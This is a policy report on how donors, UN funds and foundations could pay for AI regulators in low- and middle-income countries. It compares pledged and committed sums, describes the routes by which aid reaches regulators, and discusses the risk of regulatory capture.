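# Funding AI regulators in low- and middle-income countries: conditions, delivery and the risk of capture

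## What an AI regulator needs and what aid can pay for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict, classify, or produce text and images. Governments regulate it because it now helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and because one faulty system can wrong thousands of people before anybody notices. An AI regulator is any public body with legal power or an official mandate to oversee AI. This includes a data protection authority that stops an employer from scanning faces and a ministry that blocks a chatbot, as well as agencies created specifically for AI.

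Rich governments, United Nations (UN) bodies, development banks, foundations and technology companies all say they will help low- and middle-income countries regulate AI. These countries fall below the World Bank's threshold for high income and range from Brazil to Burundi. Donors hope to build regulatory capacity, which consists of legal powers, trained staff, technical tools, a budget, and enough independence to use them. Outside money can fund some of these much more easily than others. It also gives funders some influence, which can lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator's decisions serve a funder, a company or a politician instead of the public.

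### Who regulates AI now

Much of the action on AI so far has come from bodies that predate concerns about it. In 2023 Senegal's Commission for Personal Data Protection refused to let a company monitor its employees with facial recognition. The same year Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. Both cases appear in the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

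In January 2026 a Philippine ministry, the Department of Information and Communications Technology, used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI. The ministry cited Grok's link to sexually explicit images of people who had not consented. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI had added safeguards.

Kenya also has a seat in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. It is the only developing country in the network, according to Dias in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, though India and China have institutes or agencies of their own. A seat does not guarantee a laboratory, staff or a budget. The institutes also do not do what most people would expect of a regulator. In Kenya, the data commissioner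 did that work when it stopped the iris scans. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that the institutes' mandates cover the newest models and risks such as biological or cyber attack, and leave out the systems that already score and sort people.

Most agencies planned specifically for AI are still at the legislative stage. Six economies outside the European Union have passed AI laws that cover every sector, three of them middle-income: Kazakhstan and Viet Nam in 2025, and Uzbekistan in 2026. In Nigeria, four AI bills passed their second reading in December 2024, including one that would set up a national institute for AI and robotics. The World Bank still lists Nigeria's proposals as under debate. A 2023 Kenyan bill would create a society for robotics and AI and require licences. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*,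 describe the bill as pending and report criticism that it lacks effective means of enforcement.

### The work, task by task

An AI regulator, whatever its legal form, does some or all of six jobs, and each needs a different mix of law, people, tools and money.

| Task | Law | People | Tools | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Authority to issue binding rules | Lawyers, plus engineers who know how systems fail | A map of the laws that already apply | Mostly salaries and public consultation |
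| Receiving complaints | A right to complain and a duty on firms to reply | Case officers who speak local languages | Case-tracking software, a phone line | Steady, rising with the caseload |
| Inspecting | Power to demand documents, data and entry | Investigators and auditors | A secure place to examine data | High per case, with court costs on top |
| Testing systems | Power to obtain access to the system | Machine-learning staff, linguists, social scientists | Test questions in local languages, computing power | From modest sums to tens of thousands of dollars a test |
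| Responding to incidents | Duty on firms to report, power to suspend a product | Technical staff on call | Monitoring and a reporting channel | Permanent staffing |
| Speaking in international talks | A mandate to represent the state | Officials with both technical and diplomatic training | Access to draft texts | Travel and months of staff time |

Handling complaints is harder than it looks, because people can complain about an automated decision only if they know a machine made it. The World Bank surveyed digital rules in 121 economies and found that almost all had a data protection law, but only 43 required anyone to tell people when a decision about them was automated. The bank's report describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised grain because a government system had confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists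 and civil society groups, not a regulator, later uncovered thousands of similar exclusions.

Testing in local languages takes the most specialised staff. Dias describes what evaluators in India had to do before they could check language models for bias. They started from an American set of test questions about prejudice, which covered race, religion and disability but not caste. They cut, changed and added questions by hand, then paid people to judge whether the new ones made sense in India. They then translated the questions into seven Indian languages, had human translators check the machine translations, and developed new ways of scoring the answers.

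The computing bill can be large too. Stanford University researchers who compared 30 models across 42 scenarios spent about $38,000 on access to the commercial models and used an estimated 19,500 hours of specialised processor time on the freely available ones. A regulator investigating one chatbot would need a small fraction of that. It would probably find computing easier to get than staff who know statistics, the law and the language in question, and who have not left for better pay abroad.

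Rich countries are short of AI specialists too. A study of UK regulators by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found gaps in AI knowledge across competition, health, finance and communications. The World Bank advises building a common hub that several regulators can draw on, instead of trying to put specialists in every agency. It also sees some value in regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. A study of six AI sandboxes, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, found them most useful for teaching officials how the systems work. Financial-technology sandboxes have cost between $25,000 and more than $1 million each. If officials don't take an active part in a sandbox, the companies end up shaping the rules.

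International talks are the easiest part of a regulator's job to neglect, because nobody at home complains when it doesn't attend. A UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN system. The seven countries that had joined all of them were rich. Developing countries hold a third of the seats on the main international committee for AI standards, and the committee's definitions of "fairness" and "risk" may well appear later in their own regulations.

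### The starting gap

The most commonly cited figure is the share of countries without a national AI strategy. The United Nations reported in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) that 59 per cent of its member states had none in 2024. The share was 84 per cent among the least developed countries, the UN's list of the poorest and most vulnerable states. Okolo and Raji count about 13 of the African Union's 55 members as having a strategy or draft policy by July 2025.

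These numbers are a rough proxy at best, because a government can publish a strategy without hiring any inspectors. Enforcement is a better measure of the gap. In 2025 the World Bank assessed data protection in 53 economies against a minimum set of practices, and countries at every income level fell short on implementation and enforcement, even where the law was sound. Lack of money is one reason. Among data protection authorities in low-income countries, 43 per cent strongly disagreed that their budget was adequate, compared with 15 per cent in high-income countries.

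Cybersecurity offers a comparison because governments have been building public bodies for it for longer than for AI. Computer security incident response teams are the specialists whom organisations call when hackers break in. High-income countries host more than 500 of these teams, according to the World Bank, while only six of the roughly 25 low-income countries have one that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international association. The two figures can't be read as a ratio, because the first counts teams and the second counts countries. *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*, a Biometric Update article on digital public infrastructure (DPI), reports a consistent estimate by World Bank experts that 20 per cent of low-income countries have a fully functional team.

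Budgets for AI safety differ even more widely, though the figures are uncertain. Dias puts initial allocations for trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, and 2025 allocations for safety institutes at $82 million in the United States, $65 million in the United Kingdom, $51 million in the European Union and $36.5 million in Canada. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give an average of $10 million for the institutes in the international network. The two accounts are inconsistent, because Dias's four figures for the institutes would bring the average across the network's eleven members above $21 million even if the other seven had no budget. Either way, India and Brazil are among the best-resourced low- and middle-income countries, and most of the others have far less to work with.

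Live AI systems are rarely checked. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector. The paper is a preprint from the foundation of an auditing organisation, which has an interest in more audits being done. The total also depends on what counts as an audit or assessment (the strictest definition gives ten to fifteen), but only a very broad definition would close a gap this large.

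### The forms that support takes

A data protection authority that wants to test whether a lender's chatbot treats Hausa speakers as well as English speakers could get outside help in several ways. A foundation could give it a grant, which it would not have to repay, to employ two testers for two years. A development bank could lend the finance ministry money for a wider digital programme and earmark part of it for the authority, and taxpayers would eventually repay the loan. A donor government could provide technical assistance, meaning advice, training or visiting experts, without giving the authority any cash. A cloud company could make an in-kind contribution, such as free computing credits or its engineers' time, but this would create a conflict of interest if the authority might later have to inspect the company.

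Several donors may prefer to combine their money in a pooled fund, which the UN calls a multi-partner trust fund, and let a single body award the grants. The UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, which has a funding window for digital projects, is one example, and the proposed Global Fund for AI would be another.

Announcements tend not to distinguish between these forms. The UN uses "financing" for loans, guarantees, equity and grants, and "funding" only for money that recipients do not repay. A sum announced as financing for poor countries may therefore be largely debt.

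### What money can and cannot buy

Outside money can help to set up a working public body. The World Bank (2025) describes how, between 2014 and 2023, it helped Ghana establish a national incident response team and a Cyber Security Authority, whose contact point for reporting cybercrime people have used more than 50,000 times. In the Kyrgyz Republic it combined financing with technical assistance between 2021 and 2024 to get a government team running, and the World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists others in Bhutan, Bangladesh and Sierra Leone. These are the bank's accounts of its own projects, and the Ghana figure measures how much people use the service, not whether it solves their problems.

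An AI regulator needs some of the same things as an incident response team, and a donor can pay for a complaints line, a testing laboratory, staff training or the first few years of salaries in much the same way. But an incident response team mostly helps organisations that want help, while a regulator also has to act against organisations that do not want it to.

Examining an AI system takes legal power, and without it even well-funded investigators can fail. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches records about the same person across government databases. Officials denied it access, so it published its method and human rights findings instead of an audit. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups went to court over the city's facial recognition system, and the court ordered technical examinations. These showed that officials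 had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law allowed searches only for people on that list. The system was then ruled unconstitutional. A donor could have paid the examiners in either place, but only those in Buenos Aires had a court order to examine the system.

Donors can also pay lawyers to draft a bill, but only a legislature can pass it, and only a government can support the regulator when a company resists. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer, data protection and privacy laws, and Meta said it might leave the country. Dias expects governments that depend on foreign aid to be especially wary of such fights, because they have little leverage if a powerful country takes the company's side. If she is right, aid may weaken the political support a regulator needs, though she presents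 this wariness as a likely reaction and does not document a case.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage of AI oversight in poorer countries is fundamentally a funding problem. In their view, skills develop once somebody requires evaluations and pays for them, which no major funder currently does. Their argument has some merit, since every system they examined had fixable faults. But their work also provides the best evidence that funding is not the only problem. Two of the audits they describe, one of a child-welfare system that scores 3.9 million children and one of a public employment service, were finished years ago, and neither report has been published.

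## How much money has been promised and how much exists

The most prominent plan for helping poorer countries pay for AI capacity is a Global Fund for AI. UN officials have worked on it since 2024 and want $3 billion for it, but accounts of their latest summit, in late November 2026, mention no donors. Several smaller funds hold money, but most of it goes to data, computing and AI tools for clinics, schools and farms, and funders rarely specify an amount for regulators.

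### A fund without donors

The idea came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel set up by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In its final report of September 2024, the panel recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving countries in every region enough capacity to work out what AI could do for their development, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. It argued that no existing fund had both the scale and the mandate to do this. The closest the proposal came to supporting regulators was the panel's hope that the fund would spread common templates for governance.

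That same month UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on cooperation in digital technology. Their request, in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, was weaker than the panel's recommendation. They asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account, but did not oblige any government to contribute, or even to create the fund. The UN now lists the task as completed because it only required Guterres to submit a report, which he did in July 2025.

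In that report the United Nations proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund, to be spent over two to four years. It sorted countries into five tiers by their progress with AI. Tier 0 countries mostly have no AI strategy, few experts, unreliable internet and electricity, and very little well-organised data. Tier 1 countries often have a strategy, some computing power in universities or government institutions, and emerging but fragmented regulations. The fund would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 and help some advance far enough that development banks find it easier to finance them.

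Guterres used the top of that range at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Our target is $3 billion," he said, according to UN India, adding that this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of the very largest companies, those with revenue above $300 billion. On the same day Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. This did not rule out a contribution, because a fund that pays for computers and training is not global governance, but it would be optimistic to count on American money.

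Governments' demand for capacity-building was clear by the summer. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI* (Berker, 2026) reported that Guterres said in Shanghai later in July that he would soon present recommendations for the fund. He was still calling for it in mid-September, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

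The next opportunity was the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated agreement but expected pledges, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit ended with a Call to Action urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung reported that the closing statement included a target of about $3 billion in initial commitments, but no firm pledges or donors' names.

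A donor may have made a private offer, though one that was ready to pay would have had good reason to say so at a summit that was asking for pledges. The UN's account of the summit, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), describes the fund as Guterres's proposal. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking.

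A cheaper part of the plan has moved faster. In his 2025 report, Guterres invited governments to set up AI centres that would exchange expertise through a UN-supported network. The network now has 27 centres in five regions, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). The centres may well be useful to regulators, but a cooperation network doesn't fund inspectors' salaries.

### Who would run the fund and who would pay

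The fund would pool voluntary contributions, mainly from governments and foundations. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would guide its work. Panels of independent experts would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. The United Nations wants the fund to operate "without undue preponderance of commercial interests", but it does not define "undue" or propose a cap on votes.

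The missing cap matters because technology companies could become major donors, and donors would sit on the steering committee. In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) compared nine global funds, including the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the Green Climate Fund, and concluded that no contributor should hold more than 20 per cent of the votes. If contributors held all the votes, the fund would need at least five of them. The researchers present their principles as hypotheses because there is too little experience of AI funding to test them.

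The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, along with a yearly report on results. Its financial reporting would cover only the fund's overall spending, so outsiders could see that a country had won a grant for its AI strategy but might not find out how much of the grant went to consultants.

Guterres's most distinctive idea for raising money is for a group of large platforms to voluntarily donate a share of the value of relevant technology transactions, perhaps 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate.

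One model for this is Unitaid, a global health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. At that rate, roughly $130 million a year, the Global Fund for AI would need more than twenty years to reach its target. The UN describes its version as a donation, not a tax, so any platform could decline to join or stop paying.

One of the report's several other options is a bond modelled on those that finance Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns the pledges into bonds, and investors provide cash immediately. The donors' later payments repay the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. However, the bonds bring forward money that donors have already promised, and the Global Fund for AI has no such promises to borrow against.

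Creditor countries could also cancel debts if the borrower spent an equivalent amount on AI. A government that was actually repaying its debts would gain some room in its budget, but creditors would have a say in how it used the money. Development banks could lend alongside the fund, which would increase the total but leave recipients with more debt.

### What $3 billion would buy

The UN counts 92 vulnerable countries, which it defines as the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. If the fund raised all $3 billion and divided it equally among them, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million to $16 million a year over the planned two to four years. At the lower target of $1 billion, each would get about $11 million in total.

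The average gives a sense of scale, although the fund would not divide its money evenly. It would start with the countries that have the least capacity, and those it chose would get more than the average. Dias's figure for Canada's safety institute is $36.5 million for 2025 alone. A vulnerable country would have to pay for computing, data, models, skills and a national strategy from its smaller share.

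The proposal has no separate budget line for regulation. The UN expects regulators to benefit because legislators and officials who understand AI will write better rules. That may well be true, but drafting rules is only one of a regulator's jobs, and the fund's stated goals do not include paying for inspections or complaint handling. If a country reserved a tenth of an average share for its regulator, to pick an arbitrary fraction, the regulator would get $3.3 million in total. That would pay for a small team for a few years, but the regulator would have to compete for it with every other ministry that wanted some of the money.

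### The money that exists

A commitment is money a donor has formally promised, and a disbursement is money it has paid out. Most published totals for AI funds are commitments at best.

The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund started in 2023. By March 2026 donors had committed $8.6 million to it, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). This is about 0.3 per cent of the $3 billion proposed for the Global Fund for AI. The contributors include Germany, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Gates Foundation, and individual contributions range from just under $20,000 to $2 million.

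The $8.6 million covers digital public infrastructure, open-source software and general digital cooperation as well as AI governance. The AI governance money supported the diplomacy that led the UN General Assembly, in August 2025, to create a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. The fund is now raising money to keep both running and to help delegates from developing countries travel to the dialogue. That supports one of a regulator's six jobs, taking part in international talks. The fund's participating organisations are all UN bodies, so a national regulator could expect advice from it but not a grant.

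The fund's work on digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, may be more useful to regulators in practice. It has paid for a set of safeguards with more than 250 recommended practices. Nine countries are applying the safeguards and 16 more have asked for help. The fund wants $4 million to expand this work in 2026, almost half of what donors have committed to all its themes since it began.

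The AI4D Funders Collaborative reports a larger current commitment of more than $100 million. Its members are development funders, including the Gates Foundation, Germany's development ministry, Japan's aid agency and Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation. The group works on governance, infrastructure, skills and applications, but does not publish what share of the money goes to each. Its joint working groups cover local languages, computing, gender and inclusion, evaluation, and agriculture. The evaluation group is the closest to regulators' concerns.

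Two of the collaborative's members, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, also run a joint programme called AI for Development (AI4D). The similar names make it easy to count the same money twice. The collaborative exists partly to coordinate what its members already spend, so its $100 million may overlap with the funding for their own programmes.

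Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and technology companies, started with $400 million at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Velasco and colleagues say the money supports public goods such as high-quality data sets and open-source tools. A regulator could use a good Swahili data set to test a chatbot, but their description doesn't mention any money set aside for regulators.

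The Gates Foundation has been more specific about where its money will go. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion over two years to AI in poorer countries. 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian version of an Associated Press report, lists about $400 million for education, $400 million for health, $100 million for agriculture and $100 million for data sets in under-represented languages. These add up to the whole billion, so regulation has no separate allocation. A project could still pay for some oversight, such as testing a diagnostic tool before nurses use it, but that would check the foundation's own projects and would not give the country's regulator power over anyone else's.

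The table below shows how much each fund would give per country if it divided its money equally among the 92 vulnerable countries. No fund plans to do this, but the calculation puts the funds on the same scale.

| Fund | Amount | Stage | Share for regulators | Average per vulnerable country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $1 billion to $3 billion | Proposal, no named donors | Not stated | $11 million to $33 million |
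| Gates Foundation AI commitment | $1 billion over two years | Commitment | No separate amount | $11 million |
| Current AI | $400 million | Initial endowment | No separate amount | $4.3 million |
| AI4D Funders Collaborative | More than $100 million | Commitment | Not stated | $1.1 million |
| Digital Cooperation Fund | $8.6 million | Commitments to March 2026 | No separate amount for national regulators | $93,000 |

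Adding up the rows would give a misleading total, because the Gates Foundation also belongs to the collaborative and contributes to the UN fund. Regulators may receive some money even though figures for them are missing, since a grant for "responsible AI" might train a data protection authority's staff without anyone recording it as regulatory aid. But a regulator planning its budget can't find out from these funders how much it might apply for.

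### Why the largest totals are the least reliable

The largest figure in this field is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which African leaders announced in Kigali in April 2025. That is twenty times what UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants for the whole world. Divided equally among Africa's 54 countries, it would provide more than $1 billion each.

The $60 billion was not available when the leaders announced it. According to the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, the fund "will be established, leveraging public, private, and philanthropic capital". A fund leverages capital when it uses a small amount of its own money to attract more from others, for example by agreeing to absorb the first losses on a data centre so that a bank will lend the rest. The $60 billion is therefore a target for investment from all these sources combined. Most of it could turn out to be loans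 and share purchases, on which investors will want a return.

Three months later, the United Nations reviewed this and other announcements and found that many details were still preliminary and that several announcements had no clear source of money. In February 2026, Velasco and colleagues still described the Africa fund as proposed. They list governance among its intended uses, along with research, start-ups and infrastructure. The declaration's investment section lists infrastructure, African companies, training and research, but not governance. An AI regulator earns no profit, so private investors have little reason to finance one, whatever the size of the fund.

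Other large totals have similar problems. The UN's list of recent initiatives includes €200 billion of European Union investment in AI, which is not an aid budget for poorer countries. Microsoft has announced $1.7 billion for Indonesia and $1.3 billion for Mexico, but the company is investing in its own markets. Its investment may bring computing power and jobs, and may also give regulators there more to inspect.

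The geographical coverage is also uneven. The UN calculated that even if the Africa fund reached every country on the continent, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere, ten of them among the least developed. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* includes an overview of AI capacity-building financing announcements from 2020 to 2025. A regulator in one of those 48 countries would find an overview of payments much more useful, but donors would have to report what they had spent.

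### Falling aid

The UN expects governments and foundations to be the main funders of the Global Fund for AI, but many of those governments are cutting aid. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which compiles the main aid statistics, reported in April 2025 that aid from its main donor group fell by 7.1 per cent in real terms in 2024. In June 2025 it projected a further fall of 9 to 17 per cent in 2025. If that projection was right, aid in 2025 was 15 to 23 per cent lower than in 2023.

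Guterres acknowledged the pressure on budgets in his 2025 report but argued that cutting back on AI would be short-sighted, because the technology will shape economies for decades. He may be right, but health and education ministries could make a similar case for their own work. A finance minister who accepts his argument may move money from another aid programme, possibly one that supports courts or data protection authorities. The Global Fund for AI would then grow without poorer countries receiving more money overall.

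Private money is plentiful by comparison. AI companies attracted $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, but less than 1 per cent of AI investment goes towards social impact, according to a white paper by the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reported in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). The UN's $3 billion target is just over 1 per cent of that venture capital. Badr Jafar, an Emirati envoy for business and philanthropy, wants philanthropists to pay for what others won't, including independent evaluation and "the institutions that take a decade to build".

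An AI regulator fits that description well. But foundations have much smaller budgets than governments, and the largest recent commitment, from the Gates Foundation, lasts two years. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said it would keep pressing Congress and the Trump administration to take the lead despite the cuts to American aid.

More funds would not necessarily help if they all approached the same donors. The United Nations warned in 2025 that the growing number of AI initiatives could compete, duplicate administration and leave behind pilot projects that nobody expands. It suggested a platform where funders would share their plans every quarter and agree who should pay for what. The platform would have no money of its own, which should make it easier to set up than the Global Fund for AI. It could also be the first place where anybody asks funders how much they spend on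 regulators.

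## The routes by which support reaches a regulator

Funders usually support a regulator by paying another organisation, such as a UN agency, consultancy, training institute or university. That organisation signs the contract, hires the staff and answers to the funder if the work is late. The regulator may receive a report, a course or an expert who works in its office.

A data protection authority may want to know whether a lender's chatbot treats Hausa speakers as well as English speakers. It may have the legal power to question the lender but nobody who can test the chatbot. Help could reach the authority by seven routes, and a development bank loan, with its own conditions, could pay for most of them. Some routes could produce a test within months, while others would mostly confirm that the authority needs one.

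### A UN pooled fund

Five UN bodies, including the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, design projects together for the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund. They employ the project staff or hire consultants. Amandeep Singh Gill chairs the steering committee that directs the fund and also heads the digital office, which the fund pays.

The committee lets universities, think tanks and charities join projects as "non-UN partners". Each project's signed agreement sets out what these partners will do, and they have to pass background checks. Under the Digital Cooperation Fund's rules, they "do not receive funds or supplies" from the UN bodies in the project and have no say in decisions about it. These terms may suit a university that already has a grant for the same work, but a data protection authority that can't afford a tester would gain very little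 by joining.

The authority could still use the fund's safeguards for digital public infrastructure, which now link each recommended practice to a measurable outcome. A public tracker shows how much progress governments have made. The authority could use those outcomes to question a ministry about a new identity system, but it would need its own staff to ask the questions and check the answers.

Other UN funds have a similar gap. The UN's advisory body on AI found that existing funds, such as the Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, had limited expertise in AI and do not always pay anyone outside the UN, including national governments. Donors have reasons to like funding through UN agencies, since they deal with one set of accounts and with organisations they already know. But the money can stay with a UN agency and not reach the national regulator that needs it.

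The proposed Global Fund for AI could take that last step. The United Nations envisages the fund awarding ordinary grants for proposals with stated goals, activities and budgets, but does not specify whether a regulator could apply itself or would have to persuade a ministry to do so. The fund would also be temporary, with an exit strategy for when it had met its goals, so it would be a poor source of permanent salaries.

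### Assessments and strategy advice

UNDP has launched two tools for governments, the AI Landscape Assessment and the AI Readiness Assessment. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, also has a readiness assessment. For these assessments, an agency usually signs an agreement with a ministry, then sends its own staff or consultants to collect laws and plans, interview officials and write up their findings. The government gets a diagnosis and recommendations, which may be used in a national AI strategy.

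The regulator can benefit even if it is only one of the bodies the consultants interview. If a UN agency confirms that nobody in government can test a chatbot in Hausa, the regulator has better evidence for its next budget request than its own claims. A strategy can also give the regulator a formal role, or set up a national institute that it can ask for help.

But a strategy doesn't fund any of this. The United Nations acknowledges that many countries with strategies have no clear plans for carrying them out, and that assessments and similar services need more money and better coordination. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that readiness assessments describe a country and so never examine the systems that already make decisions about people. Both criticisms seem fair, though a minister deciding where to put a new regulator needs an assessment of the whole country before an audit of one chatbot.

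Outside experts can also assess a single AI system, which is closer to what the authority wants. Eticas, the organisation behind Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, assessed thirteen AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific between 2022 and 2026 with GIZ, Germany's development agency. Each assessment began with a survey and a discussion of its scope, then moved to a detailed session with the developers and local specialists, and ended with a report on risks and how to reduce them. The developers handed over documents, code, training data and models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute this openness partly to GIZ, which funded all the projects.

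The project left an open guide with question sets, templates and worked examples. The next team pays only to apply the method, and a regulator could use it without asking permission. The assessments were lighter than audits because Eticas adapted them to GIZ's needs. They also served funders and developers, so a regulator would still need the legal power to see a lender's system if the lender refused access.

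### Courses for officials

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, trains civil servants. In the basic arrangement for courses like these, a funder pays a training organisation, which hires the teachers, while the officials stay on their own government's payroll. The regulator does without a few staff for days or weeks, and they return better informed.

Fudan University in Shanghai does this on a larger scale through its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which develops courses for mid-level and senior officials, researchers and business people from the Global South. The courses cover AI ethics, safety governance, capacity building and international cooperation, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). The centre also hosts visiting scholars and supports a summer school for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

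Some courses train people regulators will have to deal with. UNESCO has trained judges and other court officials in more than 165 countries, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. This could matter as much to the data protection authority as training its own staff, because a lender that loses its case may appeal to a judge who has never seen evidence from a chatbot test. The UN's disarmament research institute runs a fellowship that prepares women diplomats for talks on military and security uses of AI. This could help a country negotiate, but it won't help anyone inspect a lender.

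The training organisation usually designs the course, and a general course can't cover every country's law. Germany's development agency partly addresses this with exercises in which officials draft sandbox rules, impact assessments and guidelines for buying AI, which they can adapt when they return home. Even so, most of what a course provides is knowledge held by the officials who attended, and the regulator loses it when they leave for another employer, such as a bank.

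Courses are also easy to count, which makes them attractive to funders. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a brief in which the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that figures for computing, models and training give an incomplete picture, and drew attention to expertise and relevant data. For a regulator, a better measure than attendance would be whether any of the officials later ran a test or opened a case.

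### Advisers inside a ministry or regulator

A donor could also pay for a specialist to work at the authority for a year or two. The donor or a consultancy would normally sign the contract and pay the salary, while the authority provided office space and, ideally, directed the work. If the donor already had a suitable candidate, this could be one of the fastest ways to get a Hausa test done. The specialist could write the questions, run them, and explain the results to the lawyers.

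The adviser may do the work instead of teaching local staff to do it. Staff might be busy with complaints and glad to hand over the difficult part, and the donor might be happy with a finished test. When the contract ended, the authority would have a good report but be no better able to write another. Pairing the adviser with a permanent employee would reduce this risk, but a small regulator might have nobody to spare.

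Independence is also a problem, because the adviser would see complaints and company files while someone else paid their salary. The authority would have to decide what the adviser could read and which decisions only its own officials could make. An outsider may not have the legal right to enter a company's premises or sign an order, so permanent staff would still have to do some of the work.

Consultants can do a similar job without being based at the regulator, and Eticas's work in Latin America shows why it matters who hires them. In 2020 it did three pandemic projects for the Inter-American Development Bank. It checked the ethics of AI systems proposed for emergency funding, designed a package of rules for contact tracing in the region, and supported one government's digital response. The bank later adopted the ethics check as a permanent internal tool, so the lasting benefit of that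 project went to the funder, which was the client and had staff to keep using it.

Eticas audited a child-welfare system for a ministry, at the prompting of the international institution that had paid for the system. That institution's involvement got the auditors broad access to the data, but they had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the audit is unpublished. Without publication, they can't tell whether the ministry followed any of their advice. A regulator that uses outside experts could avoid this problem by securing the right to publish before the work starts.

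### Partnership with a regulator or institute abroad

Two regulators can sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate that usually creates no legal duty to do so. Each still pays its own staff. The poorer one may get a visit from a specialist, a copy of an inspection manual, or a contact who answers its calls. If both are investigating the same company, they may be able to exchange evidence, provided their laws let them share confidential files.

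Help from a foreign regulator comes from people who have done the job, which most consultants have not. But it depends on how much time that regulator can spare, and regulators in rich countries are short of AI specialists too. The foreign regulator's priorities may also change when its government's do.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes extends this idea to ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven. The network began in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. It later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that reflects a narrower focus on measuring what AI can do. The UK government announced the change after a meeting in San Diego, when Britain took over as coordinator.

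Kenya has been a member of the international AI safety network from the start, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the first meeting. The Kenya News Agency reported that he called the network a "global platform for technical expertise".

Through its membership, Kenya has so far taken part in developing test methods. It joined an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom on how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that the organisers wanted to find out whether results change with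 the language of the test. The authority has almost the same question about Hausa, but it is asking about one lender's product, while the exercise tested the underlying models.

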